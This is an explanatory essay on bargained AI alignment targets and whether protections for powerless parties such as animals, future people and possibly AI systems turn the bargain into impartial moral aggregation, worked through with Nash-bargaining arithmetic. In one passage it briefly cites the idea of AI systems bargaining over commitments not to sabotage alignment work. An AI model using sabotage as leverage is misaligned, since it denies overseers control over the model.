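# Does protecting the powerless turn a bargained AI target into impartial moral aggregation?

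## What is a bargained AI target, and whom does it leave out?

An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or principles that an AI system's builders want it to act on. It could be a single user's wishes, a whole country's preferences, or a written moral theory. People disagree deeply and persistently about values, so almost any target will seem to some people like an imposition of others' values. One proposed solution is a bargained target, where the system acts on the agreement that parties with different values would reach by bargaining. The argument for it is mutual advantage, meaning that every party does better than it would have done without an agreement.

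Bargaining, though, leaves out those with nothing to offer or withhold, such as animals and people who will be born in 2150. A designer who finds this unacceptable can add protections for them, but then has to say what justifies those protections, since mutual advantage doesn't seem to. Political philosophers have argued about much the same problem for decades in debates about the social contract.

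### Why bargain, when one could vote or take an average?

The philosopher Harry Lloyd makes the main case for a bargained target in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (2024). He worries that AI systems might optimise for the values of one part of society and ignore what everybody else regards as desirable or safe. Other ethicists share this worry and have proposed remedies. Some draw on voting theory and would align AI with the verdicts of a "moral parliament", an actual or simulated assembly whose members represent the stakeholders' moral views. Others draw on decision theory and would have AI maximise "socially expected choiceworthiness", roughly an average of how strongly each moral view recommends an option, weighted by the view's support. Lloyd argues that both remedies miss attractive compromises.

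*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives a careful version of the usual argument against simply finding the right moral theory and using it. People disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a uniquely right answer, and this disagreement should leave everyone uncertain. A developer who picks one theory anyway lacks a justification for that choice. The problem extends beyond ethics, because an AI system also has to respect non-moral norms, and people may agree about those even less.

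A vote can miss a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider three options that two moral views score as (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with view one's score first. The paper's "parties" are moral theories that one person is torn between, but the same arithmetic applies to a divided public. If 60 per cent of people hold view one, 40 per cent hold view two, and everyone votes for their favourite option, the first option wins. The minority gets nothing, although the middle option would have given each side 0.7 out of a possible 1.

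Defenders of parliaments can answer this with proportional chances voting, which Newberry and Ord (2021) favour in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. It is a lottery in which an option with 60 per cent of the votes has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The two sides can expect 0.6 and 0.4 if each votes for its favourite, so both have reason to agree on the middle option before the vote. But then the delegates are bargaining, and the vote only settles what happens if they fail to agree.

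Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) illustrate a different problem with averaging in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They describe a donor who is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which each dollar spent on deworming pills is worth five times as much as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent confident in a theory on which the reverse is true. Suppose each per cent of her money scores 5 on the use a theory favours and 1 on the other. If she gives d per cent to deworming, the weighted average is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when d is 100, so the averaging rule sends every dollar to deworming. They would split the money, and suspect that many other people would too.

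An average also needs a common scale for comparing what is at stake for each view, and there is no agreed way to build one. Unless the stakes are limited somehow, a view with very little support can control the decision by claiming enormous stakes, as a religion might if it counts a saved soul as worth more than any number of saved lives. Bargaining avoids this, for a mathematical reason explained below.

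Whether bargaining is better than averaging or adding up utilities is still unsettled. After a long analysis of the bargaining approach, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that it is worse overall than at least one version of averaging, though they study one person's uncertainty, whereas Lloyd studies disagreement among many people. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) point out in *Intuitions of Compromise* that adding up utilities remains the standard method across the social sciences and AI development. Still, the idea of settling AI's values by negotiation has spread beyond Lloyd. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related proposal, that stakeholders negotiate the standards AI systems have to meet. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, AI systems bargain with one another over, among other things, the document that will govern the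 behaviour of a successor they train jointly.

### The arithmetic of a bargain

A bargaining problem starts with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The surplus is what agreement makes available beyond the sum of those disagreement payoffs. The parties then need some way to pick one agreement out of the many that would leave them all better off, and the best-known way is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Write u_i for what party i gets from an agreement and d_i for what i gets without one. The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, which for two parties is

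(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2).

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide if they agree, and each party's utility equals the number of units it receives. Without an agreement, A gets 40 and B gets 20, so agreeing creates a surplus of 40. If A receives x, B receives 100 − x, and the product of their gains is (x − 40)(80 − x). The bargain maximizes this product, which peaks halfway between 40 and 80, at x = 60, so A gets 60 and B gets 40.

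| Split (A, B) | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 60, 40 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 70, 30 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 80, 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Every row sums to 100, so adding up utilities can't help choose between them. Multiplying the gains can, and all else being equal, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same point with an example in which gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12.

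Nash proved that only the product rule meets four conditions for a reasonable solution. First, no available alternative to the chosen outcome may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Second, parties in identical positions must get identical results. Third, removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change the outcome. Fourth, multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must not change the outcome either. Because of this last condition, a party with astronomical stakes gets no extra weight from them. If B insists that every unit matters ten times as much to B as A supposes, every product in the table grows tenfold and 60–40 still has the largest.

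B can't escape the effect of the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. A gets more than B only because A had more to fall back on. If their fallbacks were swapped, their shares would be too. The division doesn't depend on who needed the units more or who deserved them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the general rule that a party that stands to gain little from agreement is in a stronger position.

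In their setting the disagreement point is rather unclear, because the theories in someone's head don't literally negotiate. It is clearer when real parties compete over AI. Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's), which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if most wild habitat goes with it. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so the disagreement point, fighting, is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care most about species diversity and large, majestic animals, and less about multitudes of termites. The two sides could therefore agree to remove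 the suffering animals that the ecologists value least and keep the rest, along with some robots and painless simulations. If each side values this deal at 60, each gains 10 by not fighting.

The disagreement point here is each side's probability of winning, and Tomasik thinks the terms of a compromise will follow it. A movement with an 80 per cent chance of victory will hold out for much more than one with a 20 per cent chance. Tomasik thinks this is unavoidable, even though it conflicts with democratic intuitions, and writes that "compromise bargains are necessarily weighted by power." That seems right as a description of real bargainers, but an AI developer who computes a hypothetical bargain may not have to weight it by real power.

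### What mutual advantage is supposed to supply

Even if bargains follow power, a bargained target for AI is attractive because mutual advantage is supposed to provide three things that a moral theory has trouble providing.

A bargained target is meant to give each party a reason to join. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, starts from two parties who are deciding whether to build or buy an AI system together. They might be rival nations, or a couple choosing a household robot. If the shared system isn't attractive enough to both, each will get its own, and for nations this could mean an arms race with less time for safety checks. Critch calls the question of whose values the shared system ought to serve "moot" in that case, because the shared system never exists. In the base case, each party gains 20 units by joining. Critch's formal results show that gains can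 also come from differences of opinion. When two players hold different beliefs about the world, a machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will generally leave both worse off, judged by their own beliefs, than they could have been. The better policy evaluates each player's prospects using that player's own beliefs and over time gives more priority to the one whose beliefs predicted events better, which is in effect a bet that each player expects to win.

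Mutual advantage is also supposed to give the parties a reason to keep the agreement. A has 60 under the deal and would have 40 if it collapsed, so A has a reason to keep it, provided that cheating would make it collapse. Philosophers call the problem of why people would keep an agreement when they could gain by cheating the compliance problem. Social contract theory has faced it since Thomas Hobbes, who justified government in the seventeenth century as an escape from a war of all against all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports Jean Hampton's objection to Hobbes that whatever stopped people from cooperating before the contract, whether passion or rational calculation, will also stop them from complying after it. David Gauthier, the leading modern theorist in Hobbes's tradition, replied that rational people would train themselves to keep agreements with others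 who do the same, though many commentators doubt this.

Tomasik answers that parties who will meet again have reason to behave, since cheating now invites retaliation later. But Tomasik also concedes that a race for the first general AI is close to a one-off encounter, even if there are many smaller dealings along the way. This incentive looks weakest at the last step, where the stakes are highest, because a party that could take everything and need never face the others again has little self-interested reason to keep to the terms.

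The last promise, a justification that needs no shared moral premise, matters most for AI. Margaret Moore, in *Gauthier's contractarian morality*, quotes Gauthier's ambition to generate morality from "the non-moral premises of rational choice". If this can be done, A and B need not agree about animals, God or the value of equality. Each gets 20 units more from the deal than from the alternative, and so has a reason to accept it that the other's moral opinions can't undermine. This is very appealing to a developer facing billions of people who disagree. Critch, writing from the engineering side, similarly expects disagreements to persist, though one might hope for an ethical principle so compelling that everyone would accept it at once.

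### The party with nothing to offer

The AI system will also affect the interests of a third being, C, who has nothing to fall back on, adds nothing to the 100 units and cannot damage them. A and B can reach their 60–40 agreement without C, and any units they give C come out of the 40 they would otherwise have shared. A bargain between self-interested parties therefore leaves C with zero.

C gets nothing because nobody needs C's cooperation and C can't hurt anyone by refusing it, not because C is poor. Suppose B also had nothing to fall back on, but A still needed B's agreement to reach the 100. The surplus would then be 60, and the Nash solution would split it evenly, giving B 30. A destitute party does tolerably well when others need its cooperation. If C could destroy 10 of the units, A and B would have reason to give C up to 10 units not to.

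The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an explanation for C's exclusion that is closer to the arithmetic than C's inability to sign a contract. Everyone in the agreement must benefit from including everyone else, so each party has to be able to contribute to what cooperation produces, or at least to threaten its stability. Eggers's *A challenge to contractarianism* calls it a natural misreading to think that parties are excluded because they can't sign. Modern contract theorists have in mind a purely hypothetical agreement, which no one signs, so being unable to sign can't exclude anyone.

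Animals are the clearest case. A dairy cow contributes a great deal in one sense, but the farmer gets the milk whether or not the cow agrees to anything, so the milk isn't part of any surplus that an agreement with the cow would create. Tomasik's two movements bargain over the fate of almost every wild animal on Earth, but no animal is a party to the bargain. The animals get only what one of the movements happens to want for them, and that movement's share depends on its chance of winning the race.

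Future people are in a similar position for a different reason. The living can enrich or ruin them, but they can't help or harm the living in return. One response, described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that morality does not apply to future generations at all, because they have no reciprocal relationship with anyone now alive.

Many disabled people contribute already, and many more could with suitable accommodation, so a bargain for mutual advantage has a place for them. The disabled people at risk of exclusion are those whose needs will always exceed anything they could contribute and who cannot threaten anyone. Most of the global poor, whom critics of contract theory often count among the excluded, are weak rather than powerless by the definitions above, so they would get something, but on poor terms.

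Some AI systems may also belong on the list. According to a Google DeepMind paper, *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), disagreement about whether any AI systems are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve. If some of them are conscious, their place in a bargain will depend on their leverage. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists compensation for labour, and for commitments not to sabotage alignment work, among the things AI systems might one day bargain over. A system that can make and keep such a commitment has something to bargain with, whereas one that suffers during training and can refuse nothing is in the same position as the cow. Tomasik also describes a case like this, in which a robotics company uses an effective training method that causes its robots pain. After a fight in the legislature, welfare campaigners and the company agree to allow the method only where the company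 shows an ethics committee a clear need for it. The robots end up better off, but only because people campaigned for them.

### Trustees, shares and constraints

A designer who wants C to get something can change the bargain in several ways. The easiest to picture is adding a trustee who bargains for C's interests as if they were the trustee's own. Legal guardians do something like this for children, but a court enforces a guardian's authority. C's trustee has no more to offer or withhold than C had, unless someone grants the trustee a vote, a veto or a fallback. The algebra allows this, since C's gain can be included in the Nash product as a third factor, and A and B then can't leave C with zero gain.

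To guarantee a share, the designer reserves some of the resources for powerless parties before the negotiation starts. A and B then bargain over the rest without having to consider C. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a similar device for moral theories, giving each one a budget in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it before any trading begins. In one of their cases, a demanding theory favors giving an easygoing theory's money to charity, but it has nothing to offer the easygoing theory in exchange. The demanding theory still controls its own budget, without which it would have no influence over how the money is spent.

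A protective constraint limits what the parties may agree to, whatever resources they hold. It might ban certain harms outright, or set a floor of welfare below which no one may fall. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (Beren, 2026) proposes a target under which the AI would uphold both a constitutional mechanism that keeps moral philosophy able to develop and a protected welfare floor for existing moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare counts morally. As worded, the floor would cover many animals but no one not yet born, so even a generous constraint needs someone to decide whom it protects.

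### Two kinds of contract

Whether such protections fit a bargained target depends on what the bargain is for. Philosophers distinguish two possibilities, which have confusingly similar names. Contractarianism holds that moral or political rules are justified because self-interested parties would agree to them. It descends from Hobbes, and Gauthier is its best-known modern defender. Contractualism holds that rules are justified if parties who respect one another could agree to them, or could not reasonably reject them, under fair conditions. It descends from Rousseau and Kant, and its leading modern version is T. M. Scanlon's.

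Contractarians and contractualists both expect people to justify themselves to others, but for different reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*. For contractarians, the reason is strategic, because a justification gets other people to cooperate. For contractualists, wanting to be able to justify oneself to others is part of being a moral agent. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* revived the tradition in 1971, is a contractualist even though the parties to Rawls's contract look after themselves. They choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be, so each has to take everyone's position seriously. Rawls added the veil for a moral reason, fearing that a contract with no constraints on the starting position would distribute goods "to each according to his threat advantage", as the 60–40 split does to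 a mild degree.

The AI literature uses the labels "contractualist" and "contractarian" inconsistently. Moore and colleagues contrast the Nash product with adding up utilities under the title "Utilitarianism vs. Contractualism", yet A and B could accept the same product for purely contractarian reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers both contractualist and contractarian versions of fair agreement. The formula alone doesn't settle which kind of theory is being used. That depends on why the parties are bargaining and why they have the fallbacks they do.

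Moving from contractarianism to contractualism doesn't by itself rescue C either. Scanlon's theory grounds moral status in the capacity to assess reasons, and Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists the treatment of animals and of cognitively limited human beings among the standard objections to it. The theory also differs greatly from impartial aggregation, which ranks outcomes by combining everyone's interests under a rule that ignores who they are and what power they have. Scanlon compares individual complaints one at a time, so many people's small complaints can't together outweigh one person's grave one. A protected bargain could therefore rest entirely on a moral premise and still not be a sum of everyone's welfare.

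## What is the objection, step by step?

Suppose a designer reserves 10 of the 100 units for C before A and B start to bargain. A and B then divide the remaining 90, with the same fallbacks as before, 40 for A and 20 for B. The Nash solution gives A 55 and B 35, so each gains 15 units by agreeing. Each would have gained 20 if the designer had reserved nothing for C, and the objection starts from this loss of 5 units each.

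1. A bargain's justification is that each bargainer gains from it.
2. Powerless parties bring costs to the bargain and no gains.
3. So the bargainers do better by excluding them.
4. So protecting the powerless needs another justification, and that justification is moral.
5. A moral reason to count the powerless is a reason to count everyone without regard to power.
6. So the protected target is impartial aggregation.

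Someone who accepts only part of this argument can still have a serious objection. Premises 1 to 4 support the fairly modest lost-rationale claim, that mutual advantage doesn't justify the protections even if it justifies everything else. Adding premise 5 leads to the disguise claim, that the whole target is a moral theory presented as a bargain. The aggregation claim adds that this theory is impartial moral aggregation.

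| Claim | Meaning for the 55–35–10 deal | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rationale | Mutual advantage doesn't justify C's 10 units | 1 to 4 |
| Disguise | Only a moral theory can justify the division of all 100 | 1 to 5 |
| Aggregation | That theory ranks outcomes by combining everyone's interests impartially | 1 to 6 |

A developer who concedes the lost-rationale claim has to give people an argument for C's 10 units. Conceding the aggregation claim is a much bigger problem, because the developer then ends up with the kind of contested moral theory that bargaining was a way to avoid.

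### Why the bargainers would leave C out

Gauthier accepts premises 1 to 3. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986; excerpted in Farrelly's reader *Contemporary Political Theory*, 2004), he argues that people have reason to accept moral limits on their self-interest because they do better when everyone accepts them. Such a theory "has no place for duties that are strictly redistributive in their effects", meaning duties that transfer benefits without increasing them, and C's 10 units are a pure transfer of this kind.

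Gauthier follows the reasoning a long way. Humans benefit from horses, he observes, but they don't cooperate with horses and may not benefit them in return. When one party is much stronger than another, it may do best by coercing the weaker one, and the theory gives it no reason to refrain. So C could come out worse than if A and B had never existed, provided C has something worth taking. Gauthier also worried about medicine, which increasingly makes it possible to transfer benefits to people who lower the average level of well-being. The main problem, he thought, was not the old, who have paid for their care through earlier work, but disabled people who need more services than they could ever repay. Later in the book, in a passage that Sugden (2019) quotes in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Gauthier places animals, the unborn and people with congenital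 disabilities "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Critics therefore didn't have to pin this conclusion on the theory. (Gauthier's proviso against bettering oneself by worsening others doesn't help C, because it binds only those who can hope to cooperate.)

The classic example comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. He imagined a species living among humans that was rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they provoked it. Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and that the creatures could not own property.

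Sugden notes that Hume was uncomfortable about how this might apply to the Americas. Hume wrote that European settlers had been "tempted to imagine" themselves in this position towards the native peoples, and had often thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He didn't explain what made their conduct unjust as well as inhumane. The case also suggests a practical worry about premise 2, because the strong usually decide who counts as powerless and benefit from deciding that someone does.

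How much premise 3 proves depends on the baseline used to measure gains. In Sugden's reconstruction, a convention of the kind Hume had in mind must leave everyone better off than they would be with no rule. The 55–35–10 deal passes a test like that, since A prefers 55 to 40 and B prefers 35 to 20. A and B could both gain as long as C's share stayed below 40, the whole surplus. Peter Vanderschraaf, whose book *Strategic Justice* (2018) is Sugden's subject, defends a version of justice as mutual advantage in which the rules may, but need not, protect people who can't contribute.

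So mutual advantage can permit C's share but, at least in this simple case, can't explain it. If A asks why the deal gives A 55 units and not 60, pointing out that 55 is more than 40 doesn't answer the question, because 60 is more than 40 too. The lost-rationale claim requires only that A and B can gain from a deal that protects C and still have no self-interested reason for the part that protects C.

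Premise 2 has exceptions, because some protections for C leave A and B no worse off. Two agreements might be equally good for A and B while one is much better for C. Mutual advantage gives A and B no reason either to object to that one or to choose it.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan raised a deeper difficulty with premise 2 in a 1990 essay, also in Farrelly's reader. Whether someone can contribute depends partly on rules of cooperation that people choose. A mildly retarded person with dyslexia (the terms are Buchanan's) might be unable to take part in an economy that relies on written contracts, yet have no significant handicap in a society of hunter-gatherers. More complicated rules can produce more for those able to follow them but exclude others. The choice of rules is therefore a question of justice. Buchanan argues that a theory based on contribution can't answer it, because such a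 theory covers what contributors owe one another under a given scheme, but not whether the scheme wrongly excludes somebody.

The designer of an AI target makes a similar choice when deciding whether C's trustee gets a veto. Premise 2 is true of C only after someone has decided what each party can do without the others' consent.

### Would the people who control AI share their power?

The objection has also come up in discussions of AI. On an AI safety forum, one commenter hoped for a universal bargaining algorithm that all its users, including armies and states, could verify, so that nobody would need to give any order except to stand down. A sceptic asked what would happen to those without bargaining power. The sceptic argued that the parties to the deal would be whoever is powerful now, many of whom don't care about the powerless or even want some of them to suffer, and that the deal would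 almost certainly lead to a lot of animal suffering.

The optimist replied that all of humanity would lose its bargaining power, so a friendly algorithm has to offer power to those who can't demand it. The sceptic then asked why the people with influence over AI would build that algorithm when they could build one that included only their own values.

The optimist answered that a bargain that abandons the weak will eventually destroy the strong too, though most of the strong don't see this yet. The sceptic didn't think this followed, because if the people in charge lock their values into an AI while they still have influence, the AI will already be serving them and they won't need bargaining power afterwards. The optimist thought this was probably a fantasy, since people overestimate how much they can control their "children". The sceptic asked why it should be harder to lock in protection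 for some beings than for all of them.

Neither commenter had evidence, but planning to win power and keep it is coherent, and the sceptic was right to press the point. The powerful often have a reason to protect the weak because they may one day be weak themselves. Successfully locking in their power would remove that reason. It's also hard to see why a method that reliably makes an AI protect everyone couldn't make it protect only some people. The optimist could still be right if narrow targets turn out to be harder to specify or more likely to go wrong, but showing that would take a technical argument.

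The sceptic's question is about motives, whereas premise 4 is about justification. The political theorist Brian Barry thought a theory of justice had to connect the two. His *Theories of Justice* (1989) contrasts justice as impartiality with justice as mutual advantage, which arises because everyone has an interest in limits on self-interest. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he asks what motive people have for behaving justly, what makes a set of rules just, and how the two answers fit together. As Cross (2001) explains in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, Barry rejected any theory whose answers didn't fit together. He thought mutual advantage failed this test even among equals, because of the compliance problem.

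A protected bargain looks worse on Barry's test than an unprotected one. The parties are motivated by gain, but A and B would each gain 5 units by changing the rules that give C 10. Gauthier replied to Barry that people do best in the long run if others see them as trustworthy, and that the best way to look trustworthy is to be trustworthy. That may stop A from cheating B, but it does little to protect C, because A and B can agree to drop C's share without cheating each other.

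### What kind of reason could protect C?

If gain doesn't justify C's share, a designer can look for a justification in facts about C. Buchanan names the two options. "Justice as reciprocity" holds that only those who contribute to cooperation, or at least could, have rights to social resources. (Hume's variant replaces the power to contribute with the power to do harm.) "Subject-centred" justice bases rights on features of the individual, such as needs, that don't depend on any power to help or harm others. On this view, C's hunger or pain is itself a reason to give C something.

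Buchanan thought reciprocity was a major departure from ordinary morality. If all moral rights depend on contribution, as Gauthier believed, people would violate no rights by using non-contributors in experiments on pain, or to test what different bullets do to human tissue. But Buchanan separated reciprocity from a much milder idea, that only those who contribute to a voluntary joint venture have a claim to its product. Someone can accept this milder idea and still believe that everybody has a right to some minimum, whether they contribute or not.

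Reciprocity doesn't have to be selfish. In what Buchanan calls fair reciprocity, contributors owe one another a return because it would be unfair to take the benefits and give nothing back. This reason is moral, but it still leaves C with nothing, so protecting C takes a moral reason that applies to those who can't repay.

The reason might not be moral. A and B might gain from protecting C if C's neglect would eventually hurt them, but then premise 2 is false of C. They might also be fond of C. Then C's welfare is part of what they want, and a bargain will provide for it, but only as far as their fondness goes. The developer might be fond of C too, but that gives A no reason to accept 55 units instead of 60. Unless self-interest can do more than it does in this example, premise 4 seems right, and therefore so does the lost-rationale claim.

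Whether the moral reason counts as justice matters less. Vanderschraaf thinks a theory that denies the vulnerable any of its benefits is "no proper account of justice at all". Sugden answers on Hume's behalf that justice was never the whole of morality. Hume thought fathers had a duty to look after their children and rich men had a duty to share their surplus with people in need. Sugden thinks Hume took the father's duty to be as strict as the duty to repay a debt. He also points out that the law in eighteenth-century Britain required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants, and that local property taxes paid for this support. On this reading, duties of humanity can be as binding as duties of justice, though they come from a different source.

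Justice and charity still differ somewhat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* says that people can demand justice but have to beg for charity, and that anyone denied justice has been wronged. It allows that enforceable duties of humanity may exist, but only in rare cases. For an AI target the distinction may have little practical effect, since a welfare floor would protect C equally well whether its designer called it justice or kindness. But it would affect what C's trustee could say if A and B asked the designer to remove the floor.

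### Does a reason to protect C also apply to A and B?

The argument needs premise 5 to get from C's 10 units to the other 90. The best support for this premise comes from Rawls, who feared division by threat advantage and also denied that it could count as a conception of justice. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he argues that a conception of justice has to rank people's claims by relevant facts about them that don't depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate others. Trial by combat also ranks claims, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims that way.

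Rawls illustrates the point with an example from R. B. Braithwaite's 1955 lecture on game theory and moral philosophy. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they must divide up the evenings. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has the stronger threat, so Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings and Luke 17. In Rawls's variation, Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. The same analysis then lets Matthew play whenever he likes. "Clearly something has gone wrong," Rawls writes. He thinks the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point, which theories of bargaining can't provide. He adds that the economist Amartya Sen found a similar ethical defect in the Nash solution.

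Luke is weaker in Braithwaite's version but not powerless, which is why the example supports premise 5. Suppose a designer protects C for Rawls's reason, that nobody's share should depend on power. A gets 55 units and B gets 35 only because A had more to fall back on, so the same reason counts against that division too. The designer can't consistently protect C and leave the other 90 units to the bargain.

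Barry's idea of impartiality has the same scope. In *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, Nielsen (1994) quotes Barry's definition of it as what rational people would agree to if they couldn't turn bargaining power into advantage. According to Nielsen, Barry and Kymlicka both think that Rawls mixed impartiality with mutual advantage, and that nobody can combine the two coherently. Kymlicka also thinks that, judged by ordinary moral beliefs, mutual advantage is an alternative to justice rather than a rival theory of it. If they are right, a protected bargain is another incoherent mixture, and the designer has to choose between impartiality and mutual advantage.

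Nielsen doesn't see impartiality and mutual advantage as rivals. He thinks impartiality explains what justice is, while mutual advantage gives people a prudent reason to practise it. There may also be positions in between. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010) describes one that the philosopher Allan Gibbard defended against Barry, in which people commit themselves on principle to treating well those who treat them well. Barry replied that this still excludes people who can't benefit others. That is a good reply on behalf of C, but Gibbard's view shows that A and B could have a moral reason to deal fairly with each other without being committed to impartiality.

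I think premise 5 is plausible mainly because it has two meanings.

Impartiality could mean that everyone counts for something, however little power they have, or that everyone counts equally in every part of the target. A reason to protect C easily supports the first, weaker meaning. According to Nielsen, Kymlicka holds that infants and animals matter because their lives can go better or worse. The same is true of A and B, so they must matter too. But it doesn't follow that A's fallback should have no effect on how A and B divide the 90 units. To reach that conclusion, Kymlicka adds the premise that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. Barry also starts from the fundamental moral equality of human beings, and Cross says that Barry's theory works only for people who accept its starting premises. A designer who gives C a welfare floor hasn't yet accepted the premise of moral equality.

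A duty to help people in distress is a moral reason, but not in the stronger sense. Lister reports Jonathan Quong's proposal that severely disabled people have claims under a natural duty of aid, separate from the principles that govern relations among contributing members of society. Lister points out that such a duty isn't comparative. If someone is starving, others must help because of that person's condition, not because of how it compares with theirs. The duty can require A and B to feed C without affecting whether A should get more than B. Hume's view of the weak creatures has much the same structure. He thinks we owe humanity to those who can't resist, while justice applies among those who can. He could accept the lost-rationale claim and reject the disguise claim.

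Lister, however, thinks that adding the disabled at a later stage of this sort of arrangement will seem ad hoc, as if the theorist had started from the conviction that they have legitimate claims and then looked for a place to fit them in. He would instead change what reciprocity requires, so that it limits what people owe to those who are unwilling to do their part but not to those who are unable. The same complaint applies to an AI target whose designer adds a floor for animals only because the bargain looked terrible without one. It's a fair criticism of the designer's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 90 units need a moral theory.

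Buchanan's point about the rules of cooperation could also support the disguise claim without premise 5. If somebody has to decide who gets a veto and what happens without an agreement, a moral choice may underlie the whole bargain, including the terms between A and B. This seems right about a developer who computes a hypothetical bargain from fallbacks they consider fair. It's less convincing about rival states that bargain from the power they actually have, since nobody chose their fallbacks on moral grounds. If the argument works, it also applies to bargains that don't protect C, so protecting C can't be what turned the bargain into a moral theory.

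### From counting everyone to combining their interests

Even the stronger meaning of premise 5 doesn't lead directly to premise 6. Barry is firmly committed to impartiality, but he also starts from the separateness of persons. As Cross explains it, a policy's defenders can't justify it to those who do badly under it just by saying that others do very well. Suppose a policy gives 95 people one unit of welfare each and takes 10 units from each of five others. Total welfare rises by 45 units, so the policy passes under a rule that adds up welfare. Barry asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy, and the five losers have a strong case for doing so.

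Ignoring people's identities doesn't settle the matter either. Rawls notes that the economist John Harsanyi used a restriction on information much like the veil of ignorance and arrived at a utilitarian theory. Rawls used the veil to argue for basic liberties, and for allowing inequalities only where they most benefit the worst off. Both men removed the influence of power but still disagreed about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

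The aggregation claim is easier to defend if "combining" interests covers more than adding them. A rule that ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares also takes everyone into account and ignores who they are, so it could count as impartial aggregation in a broad sense. But some protections don't rank outcomes. A ban on torturing C rules out some agreements and leaves A and B to choose among the rest, with their fallbacks still affecting the result. Including C's gain in the Nash product as a third factor instead changes how every possible agreement compares with every other.

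## Do the protections turn a bargain into a social welfare function?

A social welfare function ranks outcomes by the welfare levels of everyone counted. If protecting C turned the bargain into an impartial social welfare function, A's share would no longer depend on how well A could do without a deal. We can test whether it does by calculating what each protection gives A, B and C, then repeating the calculation with a stronger A.

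### Five ways to divide the 100 units

C now joins the example formally, with a fallback of 0. A and B keep their fallbacks of 40 and 20, and without C they would still divide the units 60–40.

Suppose the designer adds a trustee who bargains for C as a third party. The Nash solution is then the division that maximises

(u_A − 40) × (u_B − 20) × u_C.

The three gains add up to the surplus of 40, and their product is again largest when they are equal. Each party gains 13.3 units, so A gets 53.3, B gets 33.3 and C gets 13.3. If the designer instead reserves 10 units for C, A and B get 55 and 35, as the last section showed.

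Suppose C needs 4 units to stay above a welfare floor. A and B then have 96 units to divide, 36 more than their combined fallbacks, so each gains 18. Unlike a reserved share, a floor does nothing for someone already above it, so adding this one to the trustee's deal wouldn't change any of the numbers.

The remaining design changes the fallbacks. The designer computes a three-party bargain as if A, B and C would all get nothing without an agreement. Each party's gain is then its whole share, and everyone gets a third.

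| Design | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C excluded | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Trustee for C | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| 10 units reserved for C | 55 | 35 | 10 | 90 |
| Welfare floor costing 4 units | 58 | 38 | 4 | 96 |
| All fallbacks reset to zero | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

### Better than no deal, worse than a deal without C

Like the reserved share, the trustee's deal leaves A and B better off than no agreement would. A gets 53.3 units instead of 40, and B gets 33.3 instead of 20. But they could drop C and make the 60–40 deal, which would give each of them 6.7 units more.

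In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by itself. Here, A alone can get 40 units, B alone can get 20, and C alone gets nothing. Adding C to A or to B makes no difference, but A and B together can get the full 100. An outcome in the core must therefore give A and B all 100 units between them. Any deal that gives C something lies outside the core, including the trustee's deal, the reserved share and the floor.

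The core contains every division that gives C nothing and leaves A with between 40 and 80 units, including one where A takes the whole surplus, so it isn't a standard of fairness even between A and B. It also depends on what the law, or whoever controls the AI, allows people to do. If C's trustee had an enforceable veto, A and B could no longer get 100 units by leaving C out. They would get only their fallbacks, 60 in total, and the trustee's deal would be in the core. But somebody has to create that veto, and A and B have no selfish reason to, since each would lose 6.7 units.

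Resetting the fallbacks is much harder on A, who gets 33.3 units but could get 40 by walking away, even without B's help. So the reset design fails even the easy test that the trustee's deal passed, and if A is free to refuse, C may get nothing.

### What happens when A becomes stronger

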